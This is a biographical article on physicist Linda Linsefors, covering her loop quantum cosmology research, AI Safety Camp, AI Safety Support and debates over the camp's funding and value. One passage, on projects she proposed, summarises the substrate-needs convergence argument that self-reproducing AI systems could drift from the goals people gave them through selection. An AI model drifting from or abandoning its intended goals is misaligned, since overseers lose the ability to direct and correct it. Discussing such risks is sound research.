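# Linda Linsefors's career from theoretical physics to AI safety

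## From loop quantum gravity to the first AI Safety Camp, up to 2018

Linda Linsefors is a physicist who began studying AI safety in 2017. Her search for colleagues that year grew into AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research in the field. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its central technical part, AI alignment, is making those systems pursue what people intend. Linsefors later co-founded AI Safety Support, which helps people enter the field, then returned to run three more editions of the camp. She has since researched how neural networks compute. On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, she calls herself a physicist, an effective altruist and an AI safety researcher.

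Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and much early AI safety organising grew out of it. A large share of Linsefors's work has been field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and connections of a field's researchers rather than doing the research. She needed this kind of help herself before she provided it, because she held a doctorate in an unrelated subject and the few experts in AI safety had little time to train newcomers. The AI Safety Camp was her attempt to solve that problem for herself and others in the same position.

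### Doctoral physics in Grenoble

Linsefors took her doctorate at Université Grenoble Alpes with a thesis called *Phénoménologie de la cosmologie quantique à boucles* (the phenomenology of loop quantum cosmology). Grafiati's online bibliography *Teses / dissertações sobre o tema "Phénoménologie de la gravité quantique"* lists the thesis under 2016 but doesn't give the day of the defence.

The subject starts from a failure of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When physicists use the theory to trace the expansion of the universe backwards, the density rises without limit until the equations stop making sense, at what they call the Big Bang singularity. Loop quantum gravity is one attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics. In it, areas and volumes come only in discrete amounts, so there is a smallest possible area. Barrau and Vidotto (2011), two physicists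 at the Grenoble laboratory where Linsefors did her research, explained in the magazine *La Recherche* that the Big Bang singularity disappears when space-time is grainy at small scales.

Nobody can yet calculate the history of the universe from the full theory. Loop quantum cosmology is the simplified version, for a universe with a high degree of symmetry, usually one that is the same everywhere and in every direction. The mechanism is fairly easy to state, as Grain, in *A brief overview of loop quantum cosmology*, shows. One can work out the curvature of space by going round the edge of a small patch and then shrinking the patch to nothing. If the patch cannot shrink below the smallest area, the curvature cannot become infinite. The equation for the expansion rate $H$ of a universe with energy density $\rho$ then gains a factor:

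$$H^2 = \frac{8\pi G}{3}\,\rho\left(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho_c}\right)$$

Here $G$ is Newton's constant and $\rho_c$ is a maximum density, about 0.41 in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity. At ordinary densities the bracket is almost 1, and the equation reduces to Einstein's result. As a contracting universe approaches $\rho_c$, the bracket falls to zero, the contraction stops, and expansion begins, so a "big bounce" replaces the Big Bang.

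No one can observe a bounce directly, so the practical question was whether this picture fits what astronomers do see. Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion. They measure its length in e-folds, where one e-fold is growth by a factor of about 2.718, and observations require at least about 65. Linsefors and Barrau (2013), in *Duration of inflation and conditions at the bounce*, asked how many e-folds to expect from a bouncing universe.

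They assumed that the universe's main content was a single scalar field, a quantity with one value at each point in space, which behaves much like a ball rolling in a bowl. Expansion of the universe acts on the ball as friction, while contraction makes its swings grow. Earlier work had treated all states at the bounce as equally likely. Linsefors and Barrau instead went back to the long contraction before the bounce, when the field was swinging to and fro, and treated every phase of the swing as equally likely. They chose this because a flat distribution over phases stays flat as the contraction goes on, whereas any other distribution changes shape, which would make the answer depend on the arbitrary moment at which the calculation starts.

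They then followed the equations numerically through the bounce. In nearly every case the growing swings carried the field far up the side of the bowl just as expansion began and friction returned, and the slow roll back down is inflation. The number of e-folds came out sharply peaked around 145, with anything below 110 or above 170 highly improbable. That is growth by a factor of roughly $10^{63}$, where observation asks for about $10^{28}$. They also derived a rough formula by hand,

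$$N = \frac{2}{3}\left[\ln\left(\frac{2}{m}\sqrt{\frac{8\pi G\rho_c}{3}}\right)\right]^2$$

where $N$ is the number of e-folds and $m$ the mass of the field. With the paper's standard values it gives about 149, close to the simulated peak.

Linsefors and Barrau also used the calculation in reverse to limit the Barbero-Immirzi parameter, a free number in loop quantum gravity that sets the size of the smallest area and therefore the density at the bounce. If the parameter is too large, the bounce happens at too low a density and inflation is probably too short. They required at least a 5% chance of more than 65 e-folds of inflation and concluded that the parameter must be below 10.1, compared with the previous limit from cosmology of 1,100.

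*Conceptual issues in loop quantum cosmology* (Barrau and Bolliet, 2016), a review that Barrau co-wrote, suggests that the figure of 145 reveals less about loop quantum gravity than it might seem to. The review compares the result with the rival calculation, which puts the randomness at the bounce and finds a chance of under three in a million that suitable inflation fails to occur. Inflation is therefore expected under both methods. But Barrau and Bolliet add that this has little to do with the details of the theory, because almost any universe that passes through a very high density and contains a suitable field will inflate. They also note that data from the Planck satellite had come to disfavour the simple field that the 2013 paper assumed.

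Linsefors then relaxed the other big simplification, that the universe is the same in every direction. In *Exhaustive investigation of the duration of inflation*, Linsefors and Barrau (2014) found that the more unevenly the universe expands or contracts in different directions (its shear), the shorter inflation becomes. They welcomed this result because, for some parameter values, inflation lasts long enough to match the data but not much longer, so it might not have wiped out every trace of the bounce.

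Another part of her doctoral work dealt with small ripples in the early universe that later left their mark on the cosmic microwave background. It is hard to add quantum corrections to the equations for these ripples without making the equations contradict one another. In *Anomaly-free perturbations with inverse-volume and holonomy corrections in loop quantum cosmology* (2013), Cailleteau, Linsefors and Barrau worked on keeping them consistent when two kinds of correction act at once. In *Comparison of primordial tensor power spectra* (2015), Bolliet, Grain, Linsefors and colleagues compared the predictions of this approach with those of its main competitor.

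In her thesis abstract, which Grafiati reproduces, Linsefors wrote that the spectra she had calculated do not fit observation. At short wavelengths, the predicted strength of the ripples rises exponentially, which Grain traces to an instability near the bounce. Linsefors thought the mismatch counted against one particular way of interpreting loop quantum cosmology. She did not take it as strong evidence against loop quantum gravity, because the prediction relied on too many assumptions beyond the theory itself.

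### Umeå, and a reading list

By February 2018 Linsefors was working at the Integrated Science Lab (IceLab) in Umeå, Sweden, developing tools for analysing how information flows through networks. The lab brings together mathematicians, physicists, ecologists, biologists and computer scientists. Its head wrote his doctoral thesis on modelling information flows in complex systems, according to ELLIIT's *Martin Rosvall*. Linsefors had the job and had also been studying AI and AI safety online for about a year, according to a short biography in *AI Safety Research Camp*, the proposal she and her fellow organisers published that month. She hoped to work on AI safety full time soon.

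When Linsefors started in AI safety in 2017, she used a reading guide from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and found it very useful. She described this later on the Effective Altruism Forum, after someone recalled that the standard advice to beginners in 2020 had been to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts, and to talk to researchers. Linsefors was surprised, because the Berkeley centre, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours all had public reading guides in 2017. She guessed that too few people knew the guides existed. When someone complained that one of them amounted to telling people to go and read textbooks, she replied that sometimes people should.

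### The search for a "multiplayer solution"

By late 2017, Linsefors wanted to work alongside other AI safety researchers in a supportive setting. That November she went to Effective Altruism Global in London, the movement's main conference, to look for what the organisers later called a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others with the same difficulty. After discussing ideas with people in the corridors, she had a vague plan to rent a place somewhere, invite people and attempt some research together.

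The team came together largely by chance. Tom McGrath, a mathematics doctoral student at Imperial College, overheard Linsefors describing the idea at an open office hour held by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. A little later, while couchsurfing in London, she met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands. She and Ellen set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist with a master's degree in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, who had led a project of 30 software engineers at Ericsson, found the group and joined the first organisers' call. All this took about a week. Linsefors dates the programme's start to 2017 because the team formed that year, although the first camp met in April 2018.

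According to the plan in *AI Safety Research Camp*, the field was held back by having too few experts to train or organise everyone who wanted to contribute. The organisers therefore proposed to use experts sparingly, mainly to help choose questions at the start and comment on drafts at the end. Participants would do the rest in teams of three to five. Topics could come from machine learning safety, policy and strategy, human values, or agent foundations (the mathematical study of ideal reasoning agents). The camp would have no teachers and would not try to persuade anyone that AI safety mattered.

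The organisers expected that teams with so little time would need narrow questions close to existing papers, which would favour incremental work. They accepted this drawback because they wanted to produce researchers at least as much as research, and the researchers could take bigger risks later. They also set targets in advance. Within six months of the camp, the research community should consider at least three draft papers promising, and within a year at least three participants should have funding or a research role.

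### Gran Canaria, April 2018

The organisers first planned to run a pilot in a 12-person apartment in Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, and then hold the full camp in July or August. But they judged most of the applications to be of high quality, so they booked a whole hostel and ran the full camp from 12 to 22 April, which left them three months less to plan it.

The organisers' published and internal attendance figures differ slightly, possibly because of how they counted late changes. The published account lists 32 applicants and 25 acceptances, but four of those accepted could not come, which would leave 21 participants. The internal record lists 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 participants.

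After interviews, the organisers accepted applicants on condition that they find a team. Participants listed their preferred topics and, over a series of calls, were sorted into five teams around the most popular ideas. The teams then prepared online for about six weeks. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and got comments from established researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

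The teams spent most of their ten days at the hostel on research. They presented their ideas on the fourth day and had that afternoon off. The fifth and sixth days included sessions for teams that were stuck, such as "research ducking", in which one person explains a problem aloud to a partner, and "Hamming circles", in which a small group works on each member's most important problem in turn. After a free day, the pace rose again until the final presentations on 21 April. Two experienced mentors from workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, were there to help with personal or team problems but had little to do.

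The camp cost €11,572, or €579 for each of the 20 participants, not counting some things the organisers paid for themselves. All 20 filled in a feedback form. The scores, apparently out of five, were high for the camp as a whole (4.75), the other participants (4.6) and the research sprint (4.5). They were lower for the preparation phase (3.59) and team formation (3.39), and lowest for the food (3.3).

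The team working on bounded rationality (how agents should reason with limited computing power) won funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to continue. Another team wrote a blog post and prepared an addition to Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments from the AI company DeepMind, and a third began a paper. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. The organisers said they had met their one-year target for funding and research roles in less than a month, presumably by counting the members of the funded team. They thought it was too early to judge the target for papers.

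This is encouraging, but it is the organisers' own tally from a few weeks after the event. Many participants were already junior researchers or had already settled on the field, so it is hard to tell how much difference the camp made.

The organisers were open about what had gone wrong and filled 14 pages of an internal document with lessons. They had rushed out documents and compared too few venues. Conditional acceptance had left people unsure whether they had a place. One team of five proved too big for its topic and split, so the organisers recommended a maximum of four. Some participants found the daytime support sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions had got in the way of research. The plan called for using experts sparingly, but even this was difficult because senior researchers answered emails slowly. The organisers had to approach them either before the topics existed or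 too late for a reply, so the teams had to find their own advisers.

Most of the organisers were exhausted and had no intention of leading another camp soon. Several participants and the Czech effective altruism association took over and held the second camp near Prague that October, with 27 people in ten teams. Linsefors was not among its organisers.

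## Independent research, workshops and AI Safety Support, 2018 to 2022

By May 2019 Linsefors had studied machine learning and AI safety on her own for about two years and had completed an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. She described this background in *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop* (Linsefors, 2019), where she offered to teach beginners. She was by then an independent researcher, the field's term for someone who works on AI safety outside any university or laboratory. Independent researchers had no salary and usually no supervisor, and they relied on short grants, savings or subsidised housing.

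The grants were modest, and funders had some doubts about them. One of the main sources was the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives effective altruists' donations to projects meant to improve the long-run future. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report includes $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had a new doctorate in distributed computing and wanted a year to move into alignment. Adam Gleave, who managed the grant, wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception partly because a MIRI researcher was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists $35,000 for another independent researcher, Joe Collman, whom the fund had already supported twice. Gleave liked Collman's ideas but hesitated because Collman had published little, and he intended to give more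 weight to concrete output at any renewal.

It is unclear how Linsefors supported herself before 2020. She is not named in the grant list in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report or in the fund's May 2021 list. She could still have been one of the three anonymous recipients on those lists, or had money from an earlier round or another funder. The only backing she mentioned in her 2019 announcements was MIRI's sponsorship of a workshop, and she gave no amount.

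### Research from two camps

Linsefors helped run the first AI Safety Camp in April 2018 and also joined a research team there with James Bell, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. The team finished its paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, more than two years later, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose it for a spotlight presentation in 2021.

The title refers to Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects you to take the opaque box alone. People who take one box therefore tend to get the million, but the contents are already fixed when they choose, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

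Bell, Linsefors and their co-authors studied what happens when a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, faces problems of this kind again and again. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$. The predictor knows $p$ but not what the agent will do on a given round, so it fills the box with probability $p$. The average rewards are then

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

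Taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 whatever $p$ is. An agent that estimates the value of each action from experience will therefore take both boxes more and more often, and $p$ will fall towards zero. The agent will end up with about $1,000 a round, instead of the $1 million a round it would have made by sticking to one box.

The paper's general result is that if an agent of this type settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that it uses only actions that are best for an agent already following it. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the agent cannot learn one however long it trains. The proof covers agents that learn by estimating the value of actions, and other ways of learning might do better.

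Linsefors also took part in the second camp, near Prague, that October. She was in a team called Assumptions of Human Values with Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks. The team's one listed output is a LessWrong post by Kulveit, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, in which he set out his best guess at how human values and motivations work. Kulveit credited part of the post to the team, but probably little of it came from the camp itself, because he was busy with other things during the retreat. It is hard to tell what Linsefors contributed.

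### Workshops and an unconference in Blackpool

In 2019 Linsefors started running events at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England. In *Lots of Links*, her directory of AI safety resources, she describes the hotel as a group house with free food and housing for people working on effective altruist projects. Someone without a salary could work there for months on very little money.

Her first event there was a beginners' workshop from 16 to 19 August, which she taught with Davide Zagami, who had studied AI safety independently for about a year. MIRI sponsored the workshop, so it was free, including vegan meals and a bed. In the announcement, *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August*, she promised that participants would spend most of their time "trying to solve AI Safety", and added that she did not know whether anything useful would come of it. The places filled up, so she ran a second workshop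 from 24 to 27 October.

*TAISU 2019 Field Report*, written by a participant who had been thinking about AI safety for nearly 20 years, describes the August workshop. It opened with an optional day of machine learning basics. The next day, Linsefors deliberately avoided giving participants a lot of existing theory and had them "sketch" their own solutions. They picked some assumptions about how AI could become dangerous, worked out what a solution would have to do, then changed the assumptions and started again. The day after that, the group listed topics they needed to understand better, such as decision theory and AI forecasting, and whoever knew most about each one gave an impromptu talk. On the last day they repeated the sketching exercise.

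Two of the least experienced people there proposed building "compassionate" AI. The veteran was surprised to find the idea attractive, tried to work out what it would require, and ended up reconstructing much of the older case for "Friendly AI" and for MIRI's research on decision theory. The veteran concluded that even senior researchers would find the three days valuable.

A doctoral student working on AI safety asked in the comments whether this would still be true after counting what else a senior researcher could do with the time, and suspected that most of the benefit would go to the other participants. The veteran replied that the event had led to progress on problems that had been stuck for months, and recommended something similar about once a year, even to people with colleagues around them. But the veteran could normally spare only about 15 hours a week for AI safety, so several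 uninterrupted days may have been more useful to them than to a full-time researcher.

The Technical AI Safety Unconference, or TAISU, followed at the hotel from 22 to 25 August. An unconference starts with an empty timetable, which the participants fill with talks and discussions. Participants paid what they wanted, and the cost price was £10 a day. Linsefors required some experience in the field, but having attended the beginners' workshop was enough.

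She ran the four days as two unconferences of two days each and cleared the timetable on the third morning. She explained under the field report that she wanted people to have room to keep discussing ideas from the first half. The veteran thought this worked well. They used the sessions to test their own ideas and decided to drop one, a variation on AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a human judge find the truth.

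### Moving online

Linsefors planned another TAISU in Blackpool for May 2020, but moved it online because of the pandemic. She announced the change in *I am excited to announce Web-TAISU! May 13-17, 2020* (2020). After consulting participants, she kept much the same format but shortened the days. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent alignment researcher, gave a two-part talk about how an agent should reason when the world is too complex for any of its models to be exactly right. Collman spoke about unsolved problems with debate.

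A third unconference, also online, ran from 23 to 28 April 2021 with Linsefors as the contact. *AISU 2021* invited work on policy and near-term harms as well as technical research. This was a wider scope than that of the 2020 event, from which Linsefors had excluded governance when she first announced it in *TAISU Technical AI Safety Unconference*. One participant, who had never been to an AI safety event before, said the field had until then been "a distant fuzzy idea". The organisers published this comment in AI Safety Support's *Past events*, as part of a selection of feedback that was nearly all positive. The feedback shows what some participants got out of the events, but not how many went on to do research.

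### AI Safety Support

Linsefors and JJ Hepburn launched AI Safety Support as a website in May 2020 and registered it as an association in Australia that October. Both had previously organised events such as AI Safety Camps. They started it for a reason similar to the one behind the first camp, but they meant it to help anyone starting out, at whatever point they had got stuck.

AI Safety Support (2020) invited newcomers to book a call with either founder. The founders didn't claim to have all the answers, but thought they could offer a better overview of the available careers. They were also setting up a mentoring scheme and looking for mentors. A third-year doctoral student or an independent researcher with a few publications qualified, because the field was so new that these people were already more senior than most. The founders also helped expand a Slack group for alignment researchers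 that someone else had created. They hoped, among other things, that students applying to graduate school would use it to coordinate and end up at the same universities.

Their longest-running project was a series of online Discussion Days, which began in June 2020. By that autumn they held two in most months, at different hours so that people from the Americas to Asia could join. AI Safety Support's *Discussion Days* describes a format in which a speaker could have everyone's attention for about an hour and a half. The organisers asked speakers to make the session useful to themselves and not to worry too much about whether everybody could follow, since some of the audience would be lost or bored anyway. Participants then suggested topics, voted on them and split into small groups, with Linsefors or Hepburn as host. The founders saw the events as a complement to the Alignment Forum because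 they believed people should discuss early ideas before writing them up.

Linsefors also maintained the organisation's Lots of Links page, a long directory of courses, research agendas, funders, communities and jobs. In the December 2024 version, next to the link to 80,000 Hours' job board, she asks readers not to apply to laboratories such as OpenAI that work on making AI more capable. She includes their safety jobs in this warning, saying that people who care about AI safety should not assume these are good places to work.

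The founders had also planned a survey of what was holding people back in their careers, and in May 2021 Linsefors published a post responding to the answers. She later recalled an easily fixed problem from her own career calls, which was that most of the people she advised did not know they could study the curriculum of AI Safety Fundamentals, a popular introductory course, on their own for free.

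### Funding and closure

AI Safety Support was short of money from the start. Most of the people it helped were students who could not pay, and both founders were spending most of their working time on it. In 2020 it appealed for funding, mainly for the founders' salaries. Two donors had already pledged money on condition that their gifts were tax-deductible in Canada or the United States. The founders put several projects on hold until they had enough money for a year. They later arranged for Rethink Charity, an established non-profit, to accept tax-deductible gifts for them, but by November another fairly large donation was late.

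AI Safety Support then received bigger grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $200,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support. In July 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund added $25,000. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* entry also lists $200,000 from the Future Fund, which the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. The three grants came to $425,000 by July 2022, though it is unclear how much, if any, went to Linsefors.

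It is also unclear when or why her role changed. She was still organising events and writing about the survey in April and May 2021. But that July, the Long-Term Future Fund's grant covered six months of salary for Hepburn alone, so that he could keep advising people and "transition" the organisation. Bergal and colleagues described the organisation's future as unclear and wanted to support Hepburn whatever happened to it. That uncertainty is surprising so soon after a recommendation of $200,000, unless the money had not yet arrived or the difficulty was about who would run the organisation.

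Hepburn kept AI Safety Support going for another two years. In July 2023 he announced that it was on an indefinite pause, and explained in the comments that he was burnt out and the money had run out while he waited for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on a new application. A few days later, he learned that the fund had delayed because it was short of money itself. This especially frustrated him because a donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming the fund's silence meant it doubted the project. Hepburn thought better communication would have helped applicants even if decisions took just as long.

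The Australian charity behind the organisation continued to support other projects. Linsefors kept updating Lots of Links, where she now refers overwhelmed newcomers to AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group.

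## Running AI Safety Camp again and arguing for it, 2022 to 2025

Linsefors seems to have left AI Safety Support over a grant decision. She recalled in January 2025 that she and Hepburn had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 and the fund agreed to pay his salary but not hers. By her account, the committee did not like her personally. She quit effective altruism and AI safety for a year, and in 2025 she was still unwilling to write grant applications.

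AI Safety Camp's records list Linsefors as an organiser of the first edition in 2018 and then of AISC8 (2023), AISC9 (2024) and AISC10 (2025). Other people ran the six editions in between. Remmelt Ellen, from the original team, helped organise every edition except the second. He also handled the fundraising, and Linsefors was grateful that he had hired her at a time when she thought her name put grantmakers off.

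### A camp built around research leads

At the first camp, participants formed their own teams around popular topics. At AISC6, in 2022, mentors chose the topics. AISC8 switched to research leads, who each propose a project, then recruit and guide a team to carry it out.

The process began with an open call for leads, who had to write a project plan. AI Safety Camp accepted unfinished drafts and offered to help improve any that arrived in time. Any organiser could then accept a project without the others' agreement. Linsefors asked every lead in her part of the camp for a theory of change, an account of how the project could reduce the risk from AI. She accepted a project if its lead had one, the plan was reasonable, and the project was unlikely to do much harm.

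Next, the organisers published the plans and invited people to join. People could apply to as many projects as they liked, and the leads interviewed applicants and picked their own teams. Each person could join only one team and had to commit at least ten hours a week to it. Linsefors explained that people who had joined two teams in the past usually ran out of time and dropped one. The teams then worked online, for about five months at AISC8 and a little over three at the next two editions. The leads had to take an active part in the work.

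This got round the shortage of experts that had worried the organisers in 2018, because research leads did not have to be experts. Linsefors argued that planning and leading one project is much easier than being someone's general mentor, and that working alongside the team largely makes up for a lead's lesser experience. The camp could therefore grow as fast as it found people with workable plans.

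| | AISC8 (2023) | AISC9 (2024) | AISC10 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to lead a project | 22 | 40 | 51 |
| Leads admitted | 14 | 24 | 31 |
| Applicants to join a team | 219 | 240 | 418 |
| Team members joining | 65 | 122 | 156 |

Linsefors's rule of thumb was that the number of applications doubles on the last day. For AISC10 she had 172 at midnight before the deadline day, so she expected 344, and she got 356.

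Participants were fairly happy with the new format. At AISC8, the 34 people who filled in the feedback form rated their satisfaction at 3.88 out of 5 on average and their productivity at 3.50. At AISC9, 44 people gave averages of 4.05 and 3.48. (The AISC10 entry only repeats AISC9's feedback and costs as placeholders.) Fewer than half of the participants replied in either year, so these averages may be too high, but they show no sign that nearly doubling in size made the camp worse. The lowest score, 2.50 both times, was for how likely people were to ask someone outside their own team for help. The score for asking teammates was above 4.

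In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), Linsefors wrote that she expected participants' learning and connections to matter more than the projects' output, since three months of part-time work is not much. The feedback suggests that participants mostly formed connections within their teams. Some of these connections lasted, and her favourite example was AI Standards Lab, which grew out of an AISC8 project.

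### "Lets try everything"

Linsefors described her approach to choosing projects as "lets try everything". She had started more research projects than she finished and had changed her mind in many directions, which left her very unsure whose view of AI risk was right. She also thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment.

In September 2023, Linsefors published *Projects I would like to see (possibly at AI Safety Camp)*, a list she did not intend as a considered ranking. One project was to examine an argument called substrate-needs convergence. According to this argument, if AI systems come to maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, the variants best at surviving and copying themselves will spread, whatever goals people gave them. Natural selection will then gradually pull the systems away from those goals. Linsefors thought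 this was a real risk but didn't know whether it made lasting alignment impossible or was one more problem to solve. She thought the answer depended mainly on how well a system could detect and correct such drift.

She suggested adversarial collaboration on questions like this, in which people who disagree investigate together. One person would set out a position in a project proposal, and someone who thought it was wrong would apply to join the team. She also wanted someone to work out which AI capabilities would still be safe if alignment proved impossible. Another project would map the ultimate goals of different groups in the field. Some wanted an aligned superintelligence that would solve humanity's problems, and others wanted a world in which humans stayed in charge. Linsefors suspected that part of the disagreement about alignment came from these different goals, but she did not want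 everyone to settle on one while so little was known about what was possible.

### Running out of money

The camp was growing, but its organisers were going unpaid. In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's worth of salary for three staff, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, their appeal that December. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition.

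In January 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were running AISC9 without funds. They had no savings left for a tenth edition and would not hold one unless money came in. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had offered $7,000 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, but they would get it back unless the total reached $28,000. Even that would pay only for a minimal camp, in which the organisers helped the leads for two and a half months and then left them to continue on their own.

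AISC9 recorded only $160 in operating costs, for a video-meeting service, and $93,600 in stipends, which presumably came from money reserved for participants. The camp had no comparable sum for its two organisers.

Enough donors must have responded, because Linsefors announced on 29 April 2024 that AISC10 would go ahead. Some of the money came from former participants, but the total raised is unclear. But in December the organisers were still looking for money for the next month's stipends and for salaries to run an eleventh edition.

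### The case against the camp

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, responded to the January appeal by asking whether funders might have been right to refuse, and put the chance that they had a good reason at more than 30%. The camp now had to compete with MATS, a selective programme that pairs promising researchers with established mentors, and Kwa expected the best applicants to go there. He also found only two papers from 2022 or later among those the camp listed as coming from its projects. One was in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop, which seemed poor for a programme with about 50 participants in its latest edition.

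Oliver Habryka had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, apparently before AISC8. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but this time he was unexcited about nearly all the research leads and their plans, and thought they were considerably worse than in previous years. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but recommended against any grant.

Pointing to the camp's past successes doesn't easily answer Habryka's objection, because he stopped trusting them as a guide once the research leads seemed much weaker to him. The objection also applies to the core of Linsefors's approach, which was to accept unknown leads and let applicants judge the plans for themselves, on the grounds that they were adults. A funder who wants to back only the most promising research will find most of the resulting projects unappealing.

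Other criticism was about Ellen, who believed that no one could make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) safe. He had posted links to writing that Kwa was fairly sure was crank work, and Kwa doubted that Ellen could tell good research from bad. Ellen replied that he should not have shared some of the posts in such an unpolished state, but he stood by the argument. Peter Barnett, who had attended in 2021, feared that careless advocacy projects would make AI safety people look uninformed, but he thought Linsefors's projects were good or at least fine and the camp was probably good overall.

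Linsefors thought that alignment was probably possible but would take more time, so she welcomed projects to slow AI down, even though she and Ellen disagreed about why they were needed. She later estimated that without one organiser committed for the long term, the camp would have about an even chance of shutting down each year. Ellen had always been that organiser, and she considered herself too restless to replace him.

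She replied that the list of papers covered only the projects' direct output, and that most of the camp's value came from training people who later published elsewhere. She agreed with Kwa that a few researchers account for much of a field's progress and that a camp with no very successful alumni would have a serious problem. The camp had some, but she was less certain how many would have succeeded without it.

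The grants that projects later received are similarly uneven. In *Funding Case AI Safety Camp 11* (2024), Ellen, Linsefors and Robert Kralisch, who had joined them for AISC10, listed about $1.4 million in grants, of which $594,000 went to a single AISC8 project on policy proposals for high-risk AI. This is some support for running many projects and for accepting unknown leads, though winning a grant doesn't mean that a project reduced risk.

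### The price of a new researcher

The organisers had paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 to assess the camp. Two of Arb's directors were former participants, and the organisers could comment on a draft. Sam Holton, who led the assessment, had no connection with the camp.

Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They traced 101 participants from AISC4 to AISC6 and found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight of the 101, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed career direction because of the camp.

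They also surveyed participants from every edition. Four of the 24 who replied thought the camp had been pivotal, which is 16.7%. But people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, and if the camp changed nobody else's path, the true figure is four out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10% and was 70% confident in it. The cost is then

$$\text{cost per new researcher}=\frac{\text{yearly budget}}{\text{participants}\times\text{share who become researchers}}$$

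With 100 participants a year and the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000, this gives:

| Yearly budget | 10% become researchers | 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Holton and Yagudin used the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000, as their main estimate. For comparison, they calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for a year of someone's training in AI safety, with no guarantee of producing a new researcher. At the survey's lowest figure of 1.6%, though, the camp's cost would rise to between about $37,000 and $187,000, and its advantage would mostly disappear.

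The choice of editions is a bigger problem. Jan Kulveit, who had helped organise AISC2, objected that the camps were too different to assess together. Holton had relied on the three online editions partly for this reason. But those editions did not use research leads, and Linsefors did not organise any of them. The estimate therefore cannot test Habryka's complaint that the camps had since got worse. Arb also did not try to measure how good the new researchers were, which was what Kwa most wanted to know.

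The budget matters as much as the conversion rate. In January 2025, someone asked about stipends under another appeal, Remmelt's *We don't want to post again* (2025). Linsefors calculated that they made up 76% of a fully funded budget and agreed that they probably provided not much more than 20% of the value. She said she would pay them to people in low-income countries first and otherwise save the money for future camps. If she was right, a camp without most of its stipends would be much better value than the $300,000 version.

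### A little in many people

Linsefors thought that comparing the camp with MATS missed the point. She would recommend MATS to anyone who could get in. But MATS relied on a few well-known mentors, and she thought it left out dozens of other people able to guide others and hundreds worth guiding. In her summary, the camp invests less in each person than MATS does, but in many more people.

She argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong and called the second "kind of insane". Some people got into MATS after attending the camp, which she took as proof that the camp could help people whom MATS did not yet recognise. This is a good argument against closing every less selective programme, but a weaker one against a funder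 with limited money, who can admit that MATS misses good people and still doubt that the camp finds enough of them.

Marius Hobbhahn had taken part in both AI Safety Camp and MATS. He found MATS more useful, but guessed that it cost about 50 times as much as the camp, which was also easier to join because it was part-time and online. Linsefors took him to mean the cost per participant. She put the camp at $600 to $3,000 and guessed about $50,000 for MATS, which would make MATS about 17 to 83 times as expensive.

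The strongest testimony came from Lucius Bushnaq, the private donor who had given €5,000 and later did research with Linsefors. Bushnaq had attended AISC6 in 2022 and was still working on essentially the same project at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp, and that MATS could not have replaced it for him. Holton and Yagudin thought he seemed to be the most impactful of the survey respondents for whom the camp had been pivotal.

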